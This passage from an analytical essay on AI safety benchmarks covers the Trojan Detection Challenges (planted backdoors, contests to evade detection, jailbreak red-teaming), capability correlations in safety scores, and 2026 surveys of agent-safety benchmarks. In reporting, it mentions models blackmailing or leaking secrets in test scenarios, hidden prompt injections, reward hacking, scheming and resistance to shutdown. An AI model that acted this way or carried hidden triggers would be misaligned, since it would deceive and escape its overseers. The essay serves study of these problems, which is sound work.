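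Much more money was available for work that was scored. The same issue of the newsletter advertised $625,000 for forecasting world events, $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse, and $100,000 for recognising morally ambiguous situations. It also advertised the $50,000 Trojan Detection Challenge, the most direct attempt to turn a worry about advanced AI into a benchmark.

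### Trojans as a model of deception

The worry was that a deceptive AI might behave well while people could still correct it, then turn against them once it had enough power to escape their control. Researchers call this a "treacherous turn". The Trojan Detection Challenge website called trojans the "closest modern analogue", because a network with a trojan also behaves normally until a particular condition is met.

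Hendrycks and colleagues had called for such a contest in 2021, with researchers acting as both attackers and auditors. They suggested planting hidden behaviour in models to check that detectors could find a known flaw. The US standards agency NIST had been running a trojan detection competition, TrojAI, since 2019. Recent detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on existing attacks, and the new contest tested whether detection would still work when the attacker tried to hide the trojan.

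The organisers trained thousands of image classifiers on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). They planted trojans in half of the 3,000 networks for the main detection track, so that each of these networks gave a fixed answer whenever a certain pattern appeared in the image. They made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, with a penalty for differing from other clean networks so that the trojan would be hard to find. Entrants received the networks but never saw an image containing the trigger. Activation clustering, the winner at SafeAI in 2019, would not have worked because it needs the poisoned training data.

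The contest was about deceptive AI, but it used the same small images as much of the older work. This was partly because the organisers needed 8,000 networks in total, and small ones take little compute to train. They also wanted to avoid planting hard-to-find trojans in models that anyone might use.

The contest had five tracks. In the first, entrants had to identify which networks contained trojans. In the next two, entrants knew that every network had a trojan and had to identify the output it forced or the location of the trigger in the image. In the fourth, they had to build trojans that could evade three existing detectors. The organisers then used one of the best methods from that track to make new trojans for a final detection round.

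The organisers scored trigger locations by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Two equal rectangles that share half their area score 33%, because the overlap is a third of the total area. The table shows the best baseline and the best entry in each track.

| Track | Score (%) | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
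| Detect trojans | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Identify the forced answer | Accuracy | 55.7 | 98.6 |
| Locate the trigger | Intersection over union | 6.6 | 28.4 |
| Evade detection | Highest detector AUROC (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 |
| Detect the new trojans | AUROC | 60.3 | 100.00 |

The evasion score was flawed because entrants could lower it by pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%, even though such a detector is still informative. A detector with an AUROC of 30% ranks clean networks as more suspicious than trojaned ones 70% of the time, so a defender can reverse its ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans beat the baseline even after accounting for this flaw.

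### What the winners relied on

Exness, the team that won the main detection track, computed summary statistics of the weights in each layer and trained a simple model on them to separate clean networks from trojaned ones. The IUB team, which scored 100% in the final round, also worked directly from the weights. The existing detectors, which served as baselines, had instead searched for possible triggers or studied a network's responses to chosen inputs, and none did much better than chance in the final round. That round lasted only from 1 to 4 November, so the new detectors took just days to identify trojans that the baselines could not reliably detect.

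Mazeika and colleagues concluded that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which would help defenders. But the organisers had made the trojaned networks by training clean ones further, and the winning teams trained their detectors on labelled examples. Unless the clean networks had gone through similar training, a detector could have scored well by recognising traces of the extra training. The rules banned obvious loopholes, such as stored counts of training batches, but allowed entrants to use anything they could compute from the trained weights. Most winning teams also used different methods for different datasets and architectures, which suggests that they had not found a general sign of hidden behaviour.

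### The 2023 edition on language models

The following year the organisers moved to language models and changed the task. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), written by contest participants, describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. They knew that the model had trojans and exactly what the trojans made it write, so they had far more information than a real auditor would.

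The ranking used the average of two scores between 0 and 1. The first, recall, measured how closely the proposed triggers matched the planted ones:

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{b_1+b_2+\dots+b_{10}}{10}$$

Here $b_k$ is the BLEU score between the $k$-th planted trigger for an output and the closest proposed trigger. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The final score is the average over all outputs. A team that found one of ten triggers exactly, with no overlap on the others, would get 0.10. The second score measured whether the proposed triggers made the model produce the harmful output, even if they didn't match the planted ones.

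The best entries reached a recall of only about 0.16. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account by a participant, reports that sentences drawn at random from text resembling the example triggers scored 0.14, because short word sequences sometimes match by chance. The organisers' three baseline methods did worse than these random sentences, scoring between 0.105 and 0.131.

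Entrants found the second score much easier, and many got close to 1. The participant's best run scored 0.987 on it and 0.167 on recall, for an average of 0.577. About 86% of that total came from finding inputs that worked rather than from finding the planted triggers. Many different inputs will make a language model produce a given sentence, and nobody intended most of them. Someone who wants to block every harmful input should care about all of them, but finding one does not show an auditor that the model was tampered with, or how.

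TrojAI's results on language models were also poor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that detectors in TrojAI's October 2024 round had an AUROC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy (another name for NLL) above 1.0. A detector that gave every model a 50% chance of containing a trojan would have had a cross-entropy of 0.69, so these detectors were confidently wrong too often to be useful. The near-perfect results of 2022 evidently did not carry over to larger models and a different kind of data.

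### From the red-teaming track to HarmBench

The 2023 contest also had a red-teaming track, in which entrants tried to jailbreak language models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 179 participants for the smaller model in this track and 188 for the smaller model in the trojan track.

The red-teaming track was harder to score because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. In *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) told entrants that the organisers were evaluating this track by hand, contrary to Hendrycks's advice on benchmarks. In early 2024, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others published HarmBench, a fixed collection of harmful requests with an automated judge, which lets researchers compare attacks and defences without human judges. HarmBench had the same lead organiser as the red-teaming track and addressed the same problem, so the contest probably contributed to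 it, although trojan detection contributed little.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, later worked on a defence called circuit breakers, which interrupts a model when it begins to produce harmful output. They used HarmBench as one of their tests. According to the Center, it took 20,000 attempts to break a model with this defence in a 2024 competition with cash prizes. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the attackers were, but people trying to win money are a harder test than a fixed list of requests.

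### A planted trigger and an unknown aim

The organisers could score the contests only because they had planted each trojan themselves and could check every guess against a known answer. Nobody could check guesses about aims that models had developed by themselves in this way, because nobody would know which models had such aims.

This matters most for the methods that won in 2022. The training data for the main track contained about 500 networks with known trojans. A company that suspected its new model of deception would have no collection of similar models with confirmed hidden aims, and no clean version to compare it with. A hidden aim that arose during ordinary training might also lack the marks left by planting a trojan afterwards.

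The contest's triggers also differed from those of a treacherous turn. In the contest, a trigger was a pattern in an image, and the hidden behaviour was a single wrong label. A deceptive system would react to something more abstract, such as evidence that nobody was watching, and would then have to carry out a plan. Trojans in software agents are a closer match. An early issue of the ML Safety Newsletter described an experiment in which a trigger made an agent carry out a coherent, harmful procedure, although a person had chosen both the trigger and the goal.

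Planted trojans are still useful for exposing weak detectors. If a method can't find a trojan that its inventors planted, they have little reason to trust it to find one that nobody planted. Success is much weaker evidence that it can find unplanted trojans, since the method may depend on how they planted the one it found.

Failure in the contest is also limited evidence that a method would miss a real aim. The 2023 triggers were arbitrary phrases that affected the model only when someone entered them. A real aim would probably influence many of a model's decisions, so it might leave more evidence for an auditor. A method that can't recover an arbitrary phrase could still detect that a model behaves differently when it believes it is unobserved, but neither contest tested for that.

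## Language-model safety benchmarks and general capability

A better score on a safety benchmark may mean only that a model is more capable, a problem that applies to every benchmark in the earlier cases. It had already come up in OOD detection, where stronger networks improved scores more than most of the work on detectors had. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), written by a group that included Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, measured how much safety scores overlap with general capability in language models. The term means presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. A developer can do this without saying anything false, by training a bigger model and reporting that its safety scores went up.

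### From twelve tests to one capability score

Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of general ability. They built one and compared it with each safety benchmark as follows:

1. Run every model on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).
2. Rescale the results so that each test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. Otherwise the tests with the most widely spread scores would dominate.
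3. Find the first principal component, the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of test scores vary as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the model's capability score.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, turn its score round if necessary so that higher means safer, and compute the rank correlation between the two scores.

If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the capability score is

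$$C_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j B_{ij}$$

This one component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests across 26 chat models. Scores on the component ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The rank correlation, also called Spearman's, uses only the order of the models. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues call this figure the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

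For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their own capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A safety benchmark in that range is about as closely correlated with a capability test as capability tests are with one another. They count correlations under 40% as low.

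### Moral knowledge, jailbreaks and flattery

The results varied enormously. For the two vision benchmarks in the table, accuracy on ImageNet takes the place of the capability score.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (vision) | Recognises natural photographs that tend to fool classifiers | 97.9 |
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral questions as people do | 82.2 |
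| TruthfulQA | Picks the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Answers 80 conversational questions well, as judged by a language model | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| Automated jailbreaks (GCG) | Resists prompts with an optimised suffix | −28.4 |
| Gradient-based attacks (vision) | Resists small changes to an image | −41.8 |
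| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's own opinion back | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Correlations with training compute, which the team could estimate for 21 of the 26 models, were mostly similar to those with capability.

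ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure its behaviour. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS but also flattered users more. Ren and colleagues think the distinction between knowledge and behaviour may explain this pattern, but they warn against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark. Their caution seems wise, because small changes in scoring can matter as much as a benchmark's subject. The 81.2% for TruthfulQA comes from its multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether these were true, the correlation was 32.8%. A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment, and when the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

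BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a benchmark that tracks general capability can mislead people when it is used to measure safety. In its ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3% with general capability. The other half of BBQ supplies the missing information, so a model mainly has to read carefully, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ included those questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

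The two image results are hard to compare directly because they come from different sets of networks. The ImageNet-A figure covers ordinary classifiers, while the figure for gradient-based attacks covers adversarially trained ones, many of which differ mainly in how large a perturbation they were trained against. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, which alone could produce a negative correlation, so the result does not show that a more capable network is easier to fool.

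The category that Ren and colleagues call alignment, which contains MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, has a bigger problem. Both benchmarks measure whether people, or a model imitating them, prefer a chatbot's answers. People like competent answers, so a high correlation with general capability is unsurprising and reveals little about whether a capable system would pursue what its developers intended. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't capture the dangerous edge cases, but still conclude that alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from abstract arguments about advanced AI to research problems, is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their results show that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict a benchmark's correlation with capability, but not that the problems those arguments describe are unreal or that scale will solve them.

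Much the same applies to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions used in oversight experiments, had a 77.7% correlation with general capability. But a model's own accuracy on GPQA doesn't measure whether a weaker judge can reach the right answer with help from a stronger system, which is what those experiments test.

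### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

The study's clearest result concerns calibration, a central subject of the uncertainty workshops. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation between the Brier score and accuracy was 95.5%. For root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, it was 20.1%. In vision the two figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. (Both measures are reversed here, so that higher is better.)

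The difference follows from the mathematics. Let $c$ be a model's confidence in its chosen answer, and let $a(c)$ be the share of answers given with that confidence that turn out to be right. The Brier score for whether the answer is right then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

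The first part is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The second part depends only on how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Three invented models, each of which always states the same confidence, show the effect:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
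| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A and C both score much better than B, even though C is always 100% confident and is wrong one time in ten. Calibration error ranks them differently, with A and B tied at zero and C worst at ten percentage points.

The Brier score is a fair way to compare methods that adjust one model's confidence without changing its answers, because accuracy stays fixed. When researchers compare different models, differences in accuracy also affect the score. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calibration error, which works in both situations. But a model can have no calibration error and still be useless, like a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day.

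The separation was also less clear on other tests. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was 47.9%, above the team's cutoff for a low correlation. After the team adjusted the models' confidences with temperature scaling, that correlation fell to −7.0%, while the Brier score's correlation stayed at 99.2%.

### What the correlation can support

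Ren and colleagues argue that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores correlate strongly with capability, ordinary development will probably improve that property anyway, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. This is a reasonable guide to where extra effort is most useful, but it doesn't mean that the problem is unimportant or nearly solved. A rank correlation doesn't measure how safe the best models are. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, give dangerous medical advice in 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of cases, the correlation is perfect even though the best model's error rate may still be too high for patients. People may also need the problem solved before larger models solve it.

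The correlation also does not show that capability caused the improvement. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more safety training. If they stopped paying for safety training, the trend might stop.

A low correlation is even weaker evidence. It shows only that something other than general ability is affecting the score, and Ren and colleagues accept that it does not show that a benchmark is good. The other influence might be safety, the format of the questions or chance. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, varied little between models, so a small amount of noise could have changed their ranking.

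The sample was also small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −49.9% across 26 independent models has a 95% interval of about −75% to −13%. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the models were Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes, and so not independent. The 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA is less uncertain, with an interval of about 61% to 91% under the same assumption of independence.

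Hendrycks had the idea for the study and made the major decisions about its framing. He had also co-written ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and ImageNet-A, and helped organise several of the workshops. Self-interest doesn't explain the results well, because the study found that ETHICS and ImageNet-A measured little more than capability. The omissions are harder to defend. The study left out anomaly detection and trojans, both of which Hendrycks had promoted through benchmarks, on the grounds that neither had a well-established one. This reason is unconvincing for anomaly detection, since researchers had been testing it on the same pairs of image datasets since 2016.

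A better reason for leaving out trojans is that a trojan contest scores only the detector, not the model it inspects. An OOD score depends on both the detector and the network, so the team could have held the detector fixed and compared networks. The 2021 results from Fort and colleagues allow a rough version of that comparison. Across their five pretrained networks, the rank correlation between CIFAR-100 accuracy and AUROC is 70% with either maximum softmax or Mahalanobis distance as the detector. Five networks are far too few to settle anything, but the figure gives no reason to think OOD detection would have passed the test that ETHICS failed.

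Ren and colleagues considered a less strict remedy: letting researchers use safety benchmarks that correlate with general capability, as long as they hold the model constant or correct for capability. They doubted that such norms would last. The relative corruption score for ImageNet-C made this correction in 2019, but later work gradually returned to plain accuracy. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks where greater capability alone can't raise the score, and they want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

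### Tests on newer models

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. The method's first step has held up well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten capability benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation, close to the 70.8% found two years earlier.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the safety results. It covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and examines whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models alike. After eight benchmarks were dropped because their scores were unreliable or barely separated the models, tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation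 with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, which suggests that the 2024 study's results were not limited to one generation of models.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure, and that a shared judging method predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Scores on tests of refusal and over-refusal can also move in opposite directions. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so a developer can raise a refusal score just by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

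*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) divided safety into several abilities. It fitted a statistical model to the results of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors were needed to describe them. One was strictness in refusing requests. TruthfulQA belonged to a second factor, which had a correlation of 0.01 with the first, so a company that reports both as "safety" is reporting two nearly independent things.

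For AI agents, which act through software tools, the correlations have been much less stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. R-Judge's official F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 in the first nine models. The official score is also flawed because a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

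Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used more models, but their moderate correlations deserve the same suspicion.

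Pooling data from different models and languages can also create a correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages and found that models with higher MMLU scores in a language were less vulnerable to attacks in it, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average of each model and each language. Almost all of it therefore came from overall differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes besides ability.

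Tests closer to alignment show no consistent relationship between safety and general capability. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 across 40 models. The uncertainty around the second estimate was wide enough to include the first. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents would choose dangerous tools if they had them, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena's successor. General capability therefore doesn't seem to improve behaviour, though the evidence that it makes behaviour worse is also weak.

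Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed considerably in safety from one developer to another, while the link between capability and safety within a single developer's models averaged near zero. This is consistent with developers' choices mattering more for safety than scale does, though the study included only a few models from each developer.

### Two surveys of safety benchmarks in 2026

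Correlations cover only benchmarks run on many models. Two 2026 surveys looked instead at how researchers design safety benchmarks, and both found that most test familiar dangers in a simple way.

The January review of 210 benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted them by hand according to what people already knew about each risk. It classed 170 of them (81%) as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The remaining five tested well-documented failures of machine learning that safety evaluations usually ignore. The review's examples include distribution shift and OOD detection, the main subjects of the ICML workshops. Those workshops did not make their subjects a routine part of safety benchmarks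 for language models.

Pass/fail scoring was almost as common. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only score was the share of cases with a bad outcome. Only 36 graded harm by severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. The reviewers caution that their hand-coded counts show trends and aren't exact.

A pass rate doesn't account for how common each kind of request is, as one of the review's examples shows. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But in a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content made up 5.93% of the total and those about self-harm 0.05%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 9,000 failures per million conversations for sexual content and 11 for self-harm, a ratio of roughly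 800. (The review gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A user may still care far more about the 11 self-harm failures, and a pass rate doesn't account for that either.

In this respect the newer benchmarks are cruder than some of the workshops' own. AUROC, NLL and the retention curve all use a model's confidence, while a jailbreak benchmark usually records only whether the attack worked. The closest precedent is robust accuracy, which also counts passes and failures against a predefined threat. This resemblance doesn't show that anybody copied the workshops, because counting correct answers on a fixed test has long been common in machine learning.

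The May survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. The researchers found them by searching four academic databases and the proceedings of the main conferences. They recorded, among other things, where the danger came from, how realistic the setting was and how agent failures were identified. One author did the initial coding and three language models then reviewed it for mistakes, so there was no independent human check.

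Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measured safety but not whether the agent did anything useful. An agent that refuses every task would do very well on those. Only two weighted failures by severity, so on the other 38 an unnecessary notification could count as much as a payment to the wrong account. In 34, the agent acted in a simplified sandbox.

The one clear change is that benchmarks began testing agents for unwanted tendencies of their own, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. All six that did so appeared in 2025 or 2026. The trojan contests could only imitate this kind of failure by planting it. Six out of 40 is still a small share, and all six use sandboxes, where a capable agent may notice that it is being tested.

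Li and colleagues then ran 12 recent models on four of the benchmarks and found no agreement on which were safest. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10, whereas four random rankings would average 0.25. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models at refusing harmful tasks. But on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent works with, attacks on both had a success rate of 100%. Grok 4.20 completed more harmful tasks than any other model, yet it had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 40%. Results also differed between two tests of the same danger. On InjecAgent, which also uses hidden instructions, no attack on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded.

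The benchmarks do disagree, but the experiment shows less than the $W$ figure suggests. Ten of the 11 models in the calculation had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. The four benchmarks also cover three different kinds of danger, and a model may well be good at resisting one and bad at another. The results are a reason not to use one benchmark as a summary of safety, but they don't show that the benchmarks are invalid.

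Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report how every new agent benchmark correlates with capability tests, much as Ren and colleagues asked in 2024. Since the correlation can change completely when researchers add models or choose another score, they would also need to publish which models they used and how uncertain the correlation is.

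## Citations, software and deployed systems: which methods spread

Several methods that did well on the workshops' benchmarks come from papers among the most cited at their conferences, and code for most of them is easy to download. Tracing any of them into a product is much harder. Training on human feedback is the safety method with the clearest route into products, and the workshops had little to do with it.

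### Six workshop methods and one comparison

Paper Digest, a literature-tracking service, ranks the papers from each conference by how often later papers and granted patents cite them. In its March 2026 edition, *Dropout As A Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), which introduced Monte Carlo dropout, ranked first for ICML 2016. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the main paper on adversarial training, ranked second for ICLR 2018. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017), which proposed deep ensembles, ranked ninth for NeurIPS 2017.

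The same conference published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes an early version of the training behind ChatGPT. It ranked 15th by citations. Of these two papers of the same age, ranked in the same way, the one with far less documented use in products is cited more, so citation rank seems a poor guide to deployment. One reason may be that engineers who build products don't need to cite anyone. Another may be that researchers who work on human feedback can choose among several later papers to cite.

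Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between papers, and dated counts are scarce. In a 2022 seminar talk, also called *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Rodriguez put the dropout paper at about 6,400 citations. The evidence for the maximum-softmax detector is rougher. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used citation counts collected in January 2024 to choose two representative papers for each type of risk. For risks from noise and outliers, they chose the 2016 paper on the maximum-softmax baseline and the one that introduced ImageNet-C's corrupted images.

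The ranks in this table are Paper Digest's. A dash means that the works discussed give no figure or report no such use.

| Case | Method | Citations | Research code | Documented deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI | Activation clustering | – | IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | – |
| Bayesian deep learning | Monte Carlo dropout | 1st at ICML 2016; about 6,400 in 2022, according to Rodriguez | Uncertainty Baselines | – |
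| Uncertainty contests | Deep ensembles | 9th at NeurIPS 2017 | Uncertainty Baselines | – |
| OOD detection | Maximum softmax | One of two papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose for noise and outliers | Released with the paper | – |
| Adversarial robustness | Adversarial training | 2nd at ICLR 2018 | RobustBench | – |
| Trojan detection | Statistics of a network's weights | – | – | – |
| Comparison | Human feedback | 15th at NeurIPS 2017 | Training libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL | ChatGPT and later chatbots |

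The language-model benchmarks have no row because they score whole models and not methods.

The code column has the most entries, probably largely because the methods are easy to use. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* came with code and trained models. Maximum softmax takes a line or two of code, and a deep ensemble needs more training runs but no new code.

A workshop may have helped dropout inference and deep ensembles spread. Uncertainty Baselines, the toolkit that replaced the retinal benchmark's own software, appeared at the Bayesian Deep Learning workshop in 2021, according to a University of Oxford publication list. Its 24 authors included Gal, who had helped invent dropout inference, and Lakshminarayanan, who had helped invent deep ensembles. The toolkit was meant to give other researchers "immediate starting points for experimentation". A newcomer who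 installed it got working versions of both methods, which influences adoption more directly than a ranking does.

The deployment column is nearly empty, though companies rarely publish such details. None of these works identifies an engineering standard that requires any of the six methods. But there can be plenty of public evidence when a method becomes central to a product, as there is for human feedback.

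### What a citation count includes

Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their detector as a simple baseline for others to beat. People who invent a new detector usually cite it to report that theirs did better, so its citation count rises with every attempt to replace it. Some citations of Monte Carlo dropout also come from papers reporting that a newer method beat it, including papers that trained it much less than the newer methods.

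Some citations of deep ensembles come from researchers who work on a competing method, Bayesian neural networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to these networks, which they considered computationally demanding and awkward to train, so researchers still trying to improve the networks have good reason to cite ensembles for comparison.

Other authors cite a paper only for its data. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) came 13th for ICML 2022 in Paper Digest's ranking. It proposes a detector that uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability, and introduces new test sets, including the Species photographs. Someone who uses the photographs to test a different method adds one citation, and so does someone who builds the detector into a camera.

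Citation counts also include papers that criticize a method. Athalye and Carlini, for example, cited the denoiser that won the 2017 contest when they showed that it failed completely against an informed attacker. To find out how many people use a method, someone would have to read a sample of the citing papers and sort them by their reason for citing it.

### What safety researchers worked on

Benchmarks could have changed which problems people chose, whatever became of the individual methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda, is a useful starting point because it predates most of the workshops. Dario Amodei and five colleagues imagined a cleaning robot and described five problems its designers would face:

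- The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (side effects).
- It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no more mess (reward hacking).
- Its owners can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from limited feedback (scalable oversight).
- It should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distribution shift).

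Corrigibility is not on the list, but Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein included it in another early agenda. They and two colleagues had presented a paper on it at an AAAI workshop in 2015, four years before SafeAI.

Some of the five problems were easier to start on than others, even before any of the organisers chose a dataset. For distribution shift, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether it stayed well calibrated on noisy or accented speech. For reward hacking, they suggested more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a simulated setting in which an agent can distort its own perceptions. A researcher could begin the speech experiment with existing recordings, but the delusion box experiment required somebody to build an environment first.

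Three studies have since counted what researchers published. One, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019, adjusting each search until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. It found a large increase in safety research after 2015. Research on adversarial robustness was growing strongly, while reward hacking and interruptibility (searched for together with corrigibility) got less attention than other topics.

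However, the searches were not equally wide. A paper counted towards adversarial robustness if it contained the phrase "adversarial examples", but counted towards corrigibility only if it contained "AI", "risk" and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". Juric and colleagues also note that a lot of safety work never reaches a journal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Soares and Fallenstein worked, had decided not to publish most of its research.

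Their results also contain a strong counterexample to the idea that topics grow because researchers can score them. The biggest source of growth was work on making AI systems interpretable and explaining their decisions, even though researchers had not agreed on what an explanation is. Most of this work appealed to intuition, and few people had studied how well anyone understood the explanations. Distribution shift, on the other hand, which had ready-made tests, was still only "emerging", in the same group as reward hacking. (That may be partly an accident of wording, since the search required the exact phrase "distributional shift", and many papers on unfamiliar inputs don't use it.)

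Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh made a more selective review. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, and reduced 2,783 candidates to 383 by reading them. A paper had to state a clear need for safe AI to qualify. From most to least common, its risks fell into these groups:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring
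3. misspecified systems
4. lack of control, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. changing data distributions
8. undesirable behaviour, which includes corrigibility and tampering with rewards

Corrigibility comes last here as well. But adversarial attacks come only sixth, below a group that includes the central problem of alignment, so the ranking doesn't support the claim that robustness simply crowded out alignment. The search terms also favored robustness, because a paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in machine learning. The review left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people discuss much of the work on corrigibility.

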